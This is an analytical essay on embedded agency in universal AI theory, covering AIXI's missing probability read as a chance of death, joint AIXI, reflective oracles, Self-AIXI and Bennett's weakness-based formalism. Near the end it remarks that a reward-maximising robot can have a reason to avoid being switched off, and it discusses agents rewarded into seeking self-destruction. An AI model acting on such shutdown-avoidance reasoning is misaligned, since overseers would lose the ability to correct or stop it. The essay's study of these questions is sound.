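They object to AIXI because it defines rationality only for an agent much larger than its world. Their objection isn't merely that nobody can run AIXI, since theorists often learn from models that nobody can run. An embedded agent needs to approximate AIXI's reasoning, but it also has problems that AIXI doesn't have.

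### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's mathematics may already contain a place for the agent's end. Some programs run for ever without producing another output. No algorithm can identify them all in advance, so they stay in the mixture. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts (each an observation together with a reward) can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

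L = 1 − Σ P(percept | history, action)

If the only possible percepts after a fast swing have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the estimated chance of death, meaning that no further percept arrives and the agent takes no further action. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent values death exactly as it would value entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

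Adding the same amount to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it can change the policy because the value of death stays fixed at zero. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are all positive and seeks death if they are all negative.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a numerical example of the effect. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the run before the agent receives it. A reward at step *t* has weight 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step *t* with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is Σ 2 · 2⁻ᵗ · 2⁻ᵗ, or two thirds. The table also shows what happens when a designer lowers the rewards by 3.

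| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Reward after death | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.33 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.33 |

The agent prefers the dangerous action in the second row, where the designer lowered the rewards but not the value of death. Lowering the value of death as well restores the original preference.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety mechanism based on this effect. A designer could give an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous. A robot arm that could end its run only by dropping an anvil on its computer would have a reason to do so even with a technician standing next to the computer.

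AIXI's estimate of the danger also becomes less accurate the longer it survives. Suppose it starts with equal weights on two hypotheses that make the same predictions, except that the risky one includes a 10 per cent chance of death at every step and the safe one includes none. Each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the risky hypothesis by 0.9. The probability of that hypothesis falls to 26 per cent after 10 steps and about half a per cent after 50, even if the risk is real and unchanged. The agent can't correct this error through experience, because only its own death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis.

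If AIXI instead avoids the danger, it continues to believe that the danger exists. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, one that is always safe and one that is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it still thinks that the cliff may be deadly. The agent becomes confident of its own safety only by taking risks and surviving them.

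This interpretation gives AIXI a formal way to represent its own death, but it doesn't connect that death to any hardware. The missing probability comes from programs that produce no output, and it has no obvious relation to how likely an anvil is to fall. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They think interpreting it as total ignorance of what comes next is just as natural. They also prove that one standard way of valuing outcomes under such ignorance gives AIXI's usual values, so the agent's behaviour does not show which interpretation is right.

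### One distribution for actions and percepts

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI into its world. They replace the programs that take actions as input with programs that generate the whole history, including the actions, and call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses can include one in which a falling crate changes what the controller does next.

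The agent's own actions then become evidence about the world. Suppose a robot arm's chip is equally likely to be hot or cool. A hot chip selects fast swings 90 per cent of the time, and because the joints are hot too, half of those swings drop the part. A cool chip selects fast swings 30 per cent of the time, and a tenth of them drop the part. Before a fast swing, AIXI would expect a drop with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Joint AIXI first takes account of what a fast swing reveals about the chip:

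P(hot | fast) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Its predicted drop rate is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The higher figure is right if the heat influences the choice. But joint AIXI chooses its actions by planning, and if heat doesn't affect that planning, the agent will avoid fast swings without good reason.

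Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can also fail in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as the reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because one short program in its mixture copies the action. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the rewards all matching the actions approaches zero. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

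The failure can occur because joint AIXI's programs must predict actions as well as percepts. A program's weight depends on how well it has predicted both, so an adversary can choose actions that let unhelpful programs keep their weight. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalisation fixes this in deterministic environments. Normalising means dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalisation raises the probability of the correct one to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. The normalised agent eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as it keeps receiving percepts.

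The success of normalisation also shows that the lost probability was missing altogether rather than assigned to the wrong reward, since dividing by the total would not correct a wrong assignment. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die in an environment that only copies its actions. This is further evidence against treating the shortfall as a measure of danger.

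The result has two important gaps. Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to also work in environments with chance events, though this is an open question. This matters for real robots because their sensors are noisy. It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce the damaging actions itself. No algorithm can generate such a sequence, but joint AIXI isn't an algorithm, so this doesn't rule it out. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because they have no useful guarantee about the agent's own choices.

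### Three other repairs

Both AIXI and joint AIXI fall outside their own set of hypotheses. Adding the agent's policy to the set changes what the agent believes, and therefore changes its policy. The new policy may also be missing from the set. Ordinary computation has a similar paradox, because a program that could predict its own output could be written to output the opposite.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a machine outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A machine could query the oracle about itself in this way, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle instead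 answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow a random answer only when the probability equals the threshold, as it does here.

A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a computer can approximate these constructions ever more closely, although nobody can tell how close the approximation is at any point. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than any shown for the original AIXI, and regard reflective oracles as an excellent approach to embeddedness. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it knows every consequence of its beliefs. It is also unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve its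 own program.

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy, so it evaluates each possible next action by predicting what it will do afterwards. Suppose a reach around an obstacle yields a reward of 10 if a precise correction follows and 0 otherwise, while a simpler reach yields 7 for certain. AIXI values the first reach at 10. If Self-AIXI has learned that it makes the correction only 60 per cent of the time, it values that reach at 6 and takes the simpler one. An engineer would want this caution in a robot whose chip sometimes makes errors.

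Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. In the hot chip example, it could learn from its past actions that it favours fast swings, but it would not conclude that the joints were probably hot. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, and shows that near-optimality follows without them if the agent sometimes acts at random. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy, so their method can be combined with random action.

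Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) goes furthest in placing the agent inside its world. In its most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The machine can read, copy or overwrite those bits like any others, so the model needs no special rule for an anvil falling on the controller. The impact changes the agent's bits, and the actions they would have produced no longer happen.

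The model represents damage perfectly but leaves almost everything else open, including which bits are sensors, how the agent learns, and what makes a set of bits the same agent a moment later. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as a theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model measures an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the universe, who selects the bits to put into it. An engineer with that designer's knowledge could simply work out which controller would do best, and the model doesn't help an engineer who lacks that knowledge to choose one.

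### Predicting one's own actions as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea behind joint AIXI further. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, and they revise those beliefs after every action as well as every percept. Such an agent can draw the conclusion about the hot joints that Self-AIXI cannot.

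The main gain concerns other agents. Two identical robot arms might share a power supply and have to choose at the same moment whether to draw power sparingly or greedily. Each earns 3 if both are sparing and 1 if both are greedy. If only one is greedy, it earns 5 and the other nothing. An arm that treats the other's choice as independent of its own always does better by being greedy. Now suppose it believes that the other arm will make the same choice with probability *p*. Being sparing is worth 3p and being greedy is worth

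p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

so being sparing is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Causal decision theorists object that one arm's choice has no effect on the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent's choice is an event within the universe, not an intervention from outside, so ignoring what it reveals makes predictions worse.

They also show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads to this kind of reasoning. A universe in which two arms run the same code has a shorter description than one that has to specify two unrelated programs. In rough terms, the link between a policy and its environment is

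K(policy) + K(environment) − K(both together)

where K is the length of the shortest description. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, and an environment that contains a copy of it takes 1,500, the two together may need little more than 1,500. The link is then nearly 1,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that AIXI's kind of prior always connects policies with environments, and that some pairs have links of any strength.

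Their main result about prediction is that if the agent's mixture gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions of both percepts and its own actions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. They construct mixtures that meet this condition using either reflective oracles or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which can reason consistently about agents that use it. To plan, the agent must also give every possible history a probability above zero. Otherwise, an agent certain of its next action would get 0/0 when it conditioned on any other action.

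Accurate predictions do not guarantee good behaviour. An agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be evidence that it lives in a universe with terrible rewards. It then never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake. For example, a robot arm could keep using slow swings because it takes a fast swing as a sign that its controller has failed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

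Random exploration can break such habits, but it can also disable the agent, as when a robot drops the anvil on its own computer. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees of long-run optimality still hold for a disabled agent, because every policy is optimal once the agent can no longer affect the world.

The theory also keeps more of the old boundary between agent and environment than the word "universe" suggests. Each universe is still a sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and the agent is whatever supplies the actions. The agent can learn that it has begun to choose badly and that similar machines fail in the heat, but the formalism has no variable for the location of the agent's controller unless a hypothesis happens to include one. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely modify its own decision-making.

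### What a robot with limited computation can use

None of these agents could run on a robot. *Goedel Machines*, which compares AIXI with a self-improving program, notes that AIXI generally needs unlimited computation for every input, which led Hutter to design a time-bounded version, AIXI(t,l). Limiting time and program length does not by itself make the search practical, since there are about 10³⁰ programs 100 bits long. Bounded optimality accounts for running time but assumes the machine stays intact, so neither theory covers a slow controller that can also break.

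Meulemans and colleagues see large neural networks that predict both actions and observations as a practical counterpart to their agents. They expect any such network to lose the property their proofs depend on, because its possible predictions will almost certainly not include the true universe, which contains the network itself. They leave open whether the benefits would fade gradually or disappear. Their proof of consistent prediction between agents also requires all the agents to consult the same oracle, and robots from different manufacturers share nothing like it.

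Some of the lessons hold without AIXI's idealisations. A robot that has survived 50 overheatings has the same problem as AIXI, because its record contains no fatal overheatings. A manufacturer with records of 200 identical arms, 20 of which failed when they overheated, can estimate the risk at 10 per cent. Engineers should therefore supply the risk of destruction from records of other machines instead of leaving each robot to infer it from its own survival. They also need to set the value of "destroyed" explicitly, and adjust it whenever they shift the other rewards.

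An agent can predict its own behaviour without an oracle. Real-time chunking already does a little of this when it plans a new movement around the actions the robot has committed to. A robot arm could also record how often its controller misses a deadline or sends a faulty command, and choose movements that allow for these errors. A POMDP can include this record in its state.

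## Bennett's formalism with no separate agent

Most of the embedded versions of AIXI keep a component that supplies the actions and change that component's beliefs about itself. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, leaves that component out. In his formalism, mind, body and surroundings all consist of facts about one world, and no policy outside that world supplies actions to it.

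He starts from an objection to the idea of intelligent software. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, writes f₁ for a program, f₂ for the hardware that interprets it and f₃ for the world in which it succeeds or fails. Its performance is then

f₃( f₂( f₁ ) )

Changing f₂ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same. If a technician crosses two wires in a robot arm so that the command "slow" produces a fast swing, the arm starts dropping parts while running the same program. Bennett uses the term "computational dualism" for ignoring the result's dependence on f₂. Descartes thought an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland, and Bennett thinks AI researchers have replaced the gland with an interpreter.

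### How the reference machine can ruin AIXI

Bennett's main evidence is a theorem about AIXI's dependence on its reference machine *U*, which determines each program's length and therefore its weight. The choice of *U* hardly matters for prediction, since a different machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that also acts has no such guarantee.

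They take any computable policy π and construct a hypothesis that agrees with AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, the hypothesis predicts zero reward forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε), for a small ε. Following π never produces evidence against the zero-reward prediction, so these weights stay the same.

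Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, π always uses slow swings, and slow swings earn 0.5. The ordinary mixture expects 0.9 from fast swings. With ε at 0.1, AIXI values a fast swing at

(0.1 / 1.1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.08

It therefore never tries one. The machine that causes this need not be very unusual, because a program written for the ordinary machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run on it.

The result also affects Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for some machines, doing nothing, which is the unpowered walker's policy, scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence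 relative to the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration, which leaves the agent's initial bias in place. More exploration helps, but an agent that explores enough to overcome the bias from any reference machine has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Another possible fix is to find a natural reference machine. They report that Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one failed, and that requiring short translations to and from some standard machine only replaces the choice of reference machine with the choice of standard machine.

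The theorem supports Bennett's charge less directly than he suggests. The machine *U* determines how AIXI weighs its hypotheses, not how hardware turns its choices into movement. Crossing the arm's wires changes f₂ but not *U*. The theorem shows that a learner's success depends on its initial assumptions, which is true of any learner that explores too little.

The standard model already accounts for crossed wires, since they are part of the transition probabilities and a policy's value is defined only relative to those probabilities. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality also includes the processor. Bennett's objection is a good one against claims about what a program could achieve on any hardware, but not against ranking controllers for a particular arm.

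### States, vocabularies and statements

Bennett calls his alternative pancomputational enactivism. It combines enactivism with pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. A robot joint that turns through four positions can illustrate its definitions.

- A state is the whole environment at one point, for instance at one moment. Bennett assumes nothing about what a state contains. For the joint, the states are the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4.
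- A declarative program is a set of states, those in which it is true. Unlike an ordinary program, it doesn't run. Three switches on the joint give a = {1, 2}, b = {2, 3} and c = {3, 4}, so switch b is closed at positions 2 and 3.
- A vocabulary is a finite set of programs, here a, b and c. It represents the embodiment. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, hold that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because they would then be the same body.
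- A statement is a set of programs from the vocabulary that are all true in some state. {a, b} is a statement because both switches are closed at position 2. {a, c} is not, because no position closes both.
- A completion of a statement is any statement that contains it, including itself. A statement's weakness is the number of its completions.

The three switches allow six statements.

| Statement | True at positions | Completions | Weakness |
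|---|---|---|---|
| { } | 1, 2, 3, 4 | all six | 6 |
| {a} | 1, 2 | {a}, {a, b} | 2 |
| {b} | 2, 3 | {b}, {a, b}, {b, c} | 3 |
| {c} | 3, 4 | {c}, {b, c} | 2 |
| {a, b} | 2 | {a, b} | 1 |
| {b, c} | 3 | {b, c} | 1 |

A task consists of some statements that serve as inputs and a list of the correct outputs, which are completions of those inputs. A policy is also a statement, and it works as a constraint. Given an input, the system may produce any completion of the input that is also a completion of the policy. The policy π is correct if it permits all the correct outputs and nothing else:

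(completions of the inputs) ∩ (completions of π) = correct outputs

The system learns by finding the policies that are correct for its examples and choosing the weakest. Bennett sums this up as the rule that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

If {a} and {b} are both correct, the system prefers {b} because it has three completions and {a} has two. But in this vocabulary, both can be correct only if {a, b} is the sole input. The only completion of {a, b} is itself, so the system has nothing to decide. The empty statement is also correct in that case, and it is weaker than both {a} and {b}.

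In a more useful task, the input is {a} and the correct output is {a, b}. This means that switch a is closed and the joint should move so that b closes too. The policies {b} and {a, b} are both correct, and the system chooses {b}. Suppose it then receives the input {c}, for which the correct output is {b, c}. The policy {b} still works, but {a, b} permits no output because a and c can't both be closed.

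These definitions don't separate an agent from an environment. Inputs serve as observations and outputs as actions, but both are statements about the same states, so there is no need to settle whether the joint belongs to the agent. The formalism also leaves out much of what a POMDP contains. Outputs are either correct or incorrect, and there are no rewards or probabilities for weighing a small chance of dropping a part against the time lost by moving slowly.

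The formalism also doesn't require the states to be ordered in time. Bennett's later work, which he calls Stack Theory, treats a system as layers, each of which interprets the one above it, as a processor interprets machine code. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (Bennett, 2026) adds windows of time to this theory and shows that two statements can each become true within a window without ever being true together. For example, if the joint turns backwards from position 1 through 4 to 3, switches a and b both close during the movement, but never at the same time. Bennett uses this result to argue about consciousness in machines that compute one step at a time.

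### The arithmetic experiments

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) tested weakness against AIXI's preference for short descriptions, using binary addition and multiplication. Each correct line of arithmetic was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, which makes 16 lines per operation. Bennett gave the program between 4 and 14 of these lines, and it derived the weakest rule that fitted them and the shortest. He then deleted one bit from all 16 lines and used each rule to restore it. A rule counted as generalising if it reproduced exactly the 16 correct lines. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

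| Operation | Lines seen | Weakest rule generalised | Shortest rule generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule generalised more often than the shortest rule in every row, by a factor of 1.1 to 5. Both extremes come from trials with six lines, where neither rule succeeded often. With 10 or 14 lines, the weakest rule generalised two to three times as often. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, gives the improvement as 110 to 500 per cent. The correct range is 10 to 400 per cent, because a rate 1.1 times as high is an improvement of 10 per cent.

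Bennett also reports the average share of the 16 correct lines that each rule reproduced. For addition with 14 examples, this was 98 per cent against 91 per cent. The measure favours permissive rules because it doesn't penalise a rule for also permitting wrong lines.

The experiment ran as a Python script with no physical body, and Bennett chose the vocabulary that represented its embodiment. His 2025 survey, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, relies on the same arithmetic to compare weak rules with short ones. In it, he recommends leaving as much control as possible to the lower layers of a system and mentions soft robots as an early example. This is close to what roboticists mean by morphological computation, but the survey doesn't report testing the two kinds of rules on such a robot.

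### What the optimality proof counts

Bennett also claims to have proved that weakness is the best guide. If every task in a vocabulary is equally likely, he argues, no other way of choosing a policy does at least as well on all tasks and better on some. He gives the probability that a policy will be correct for a random task as

2^(weakness of the policy) / 2^(number of statements)

For the joint, this is 8/64 for {b}, 4/64 for {a}, and 64/64 for the empty policy, which permits every output. But by Bennett's definition, the empty policy is correct only for tasks in which no available output is wrong, so it can't be certain to succeed.

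The formula counts every set of correct outputs that a policy permits, even if the policy also permits wrong ones. The joint example shows the difference if we keep {a, b} as the only correct completion of the input {a} and add the input {c}, whose completions are {c} and {b, c}. The new input has four possible sets of correct outputs.

| Correct outputs for {c} | Is {b} correct? | Is {a, b} correct? |
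|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes |
| {c} only | no | no |
| {b, c} only | yes | no |
| both | no | no |

Each policy is correct in one case out of four. The same holds in general, because any policy permits exactly one set of outputs for a given set of inputs. So a uniform distribution over tasks, taken literally, gives weak policies no advantage.

Bennett could reply that a task is not sensible if one of its inputs has no correct output. Removing the first row leaves {b} correct in one case out of three and {a, b} in none, so the weaker policy does better. But when every input has a correct output, the weakest correct policy is always also the shortest. Any two correct policies differ only by programs that every input already contains, as {b} and {a, b} differ by a. Dropping those programs makes a policy shorter and weaker but keeps it correct. Bennett gives a counterexample in which the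 weakest correct policy is not the shortest, but the inputs and policies it uses are not among the six statements in its language.

The arithmetic experiment avoids this difficulty because its rules are logical formulas, and a short formula can exclude a great deal. The experiment is still evidence that permissive rules generalise well in small arithmetic problems, but the theorem does not explain why.

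Even a repaired proof would need a reason to treat all tasks as equally likely. Bennett's reason is that any other distribution would mean that the environment prefers some goals to others. Treating tasks as equally likely may be fair for an uninhabited environment, but a robot's tasks are selected by people who want particular things done, and the same friction and gravity apply to all of them. Bennett accepts that another method can do better on selected tasks. He also argues that natural selection shapes the vocabularies of organisms, which presupposes that some tasks matter more for survival than others.

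### Whether the vocabulary brings the relativity back

Weakness depends on a vocabulary, much as AIXI's behaviour depends on a reference machine. For example, an engineer might replace switch c on the joint with a switch d that closes at positions 1 and 4, leaving switches a and b unchanged.

| Vocabulary | Weakness of {a} | Weakness of {b} | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 3 | {b} |
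| a, b, d | 3 | 2 | {a} |

The preference has reversed, although {a} and {b} are true at the same positions as before. If the vocabulary instead contains all 16 sets of positions, which Bennett calls having no abstraction, {a} and {b} have 248 completions each, so the preference for {b} came entirely from the choice of switches.

Bennett would not regard this as an objection, because he wants the body to affect what a system learns. A vocabulary is also supposed to describe hardware, so an engineer can check whether switch c exists, whereas no inspection could show which reference machine is right for AIXI. But the modeller still has to decide which hardware to include. Bennett suggests taking all the programs that concern one particular computer. For a robot arm, the modeller could include only the computer, add the joints, or add the gripper as well, and policies can rank differently under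 these vocabularies. This is the boundary problem that Abel and colleagues described, but it now concerns the vocabulary instead of the agent.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* tries to remove the dependence on a particular vocabulary. Bennett argues that with no abstraction, a single program can express any policy, so all policies are equally simple and simplicity cannot predict which will generalise. That would leave only weakness, which he considers a matter of function rather than form, as a predictor. The proof replaces a statement with one program that is true in the same states, and wrongly assumes that the completions stay the same. If e is true only at position 2, then {e} and {a, b} are true in the same state, but completions of {a, b} must contain both a and b, and completions of {e} need not. With all 16 programs available, {e} has 128 completions and {a, b} has 64. Weakness, as he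 defines it, therefore also depends on how the system expresses a policy.

### Safer but more limited

Bennett infers from his formalism that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can adapt to about as wide a range of tasks as people can, will be "safer, but more limited" than researchers have supposed. His upper bound on intelligence combines the weakest correct policy with the best vocabulary for the task. He shows that the best vocabulary is the one with no abstraction, which no finite machine can have, and adds that a very large vocabulary could make learning intractable. In his view, researchers have supposed otherwise because their work on AGI's risks assumes computational dualism.

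The claim that AGI will be limited is true of any physical system, including a person. The limit would matter for safety if it were near human ability, but we can't tell from the bound whether it is. Machines can have larger vocabularies than people, since engineers can add sensors, memory and processors. If performance depends on hardware as much as Bennett thinks, better hardware could also make an existing program more capable without changing its code.

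A machine doesn't need unlimited intelligence to be dangerous. An industrial arm with a simple program can kill someone who stands in its way. The main arguments about risk also don't depend on AI being software without a body, since a reward-maximising robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever processor it runs on.

Weak policies may be a hazard. Bennett writes in *No Selves, No Consciousness* that this kind of learning favours rules that "keep many futures open". In the joint example, {a, b} permitted no output for the unfamiliar input {c}, which an engineer could treat as a signal to stop and ask for help. The weaker policy {b} moved the joint to position 3. That was the correct output in the example, but in a factory the joint might have hit someone's hand.
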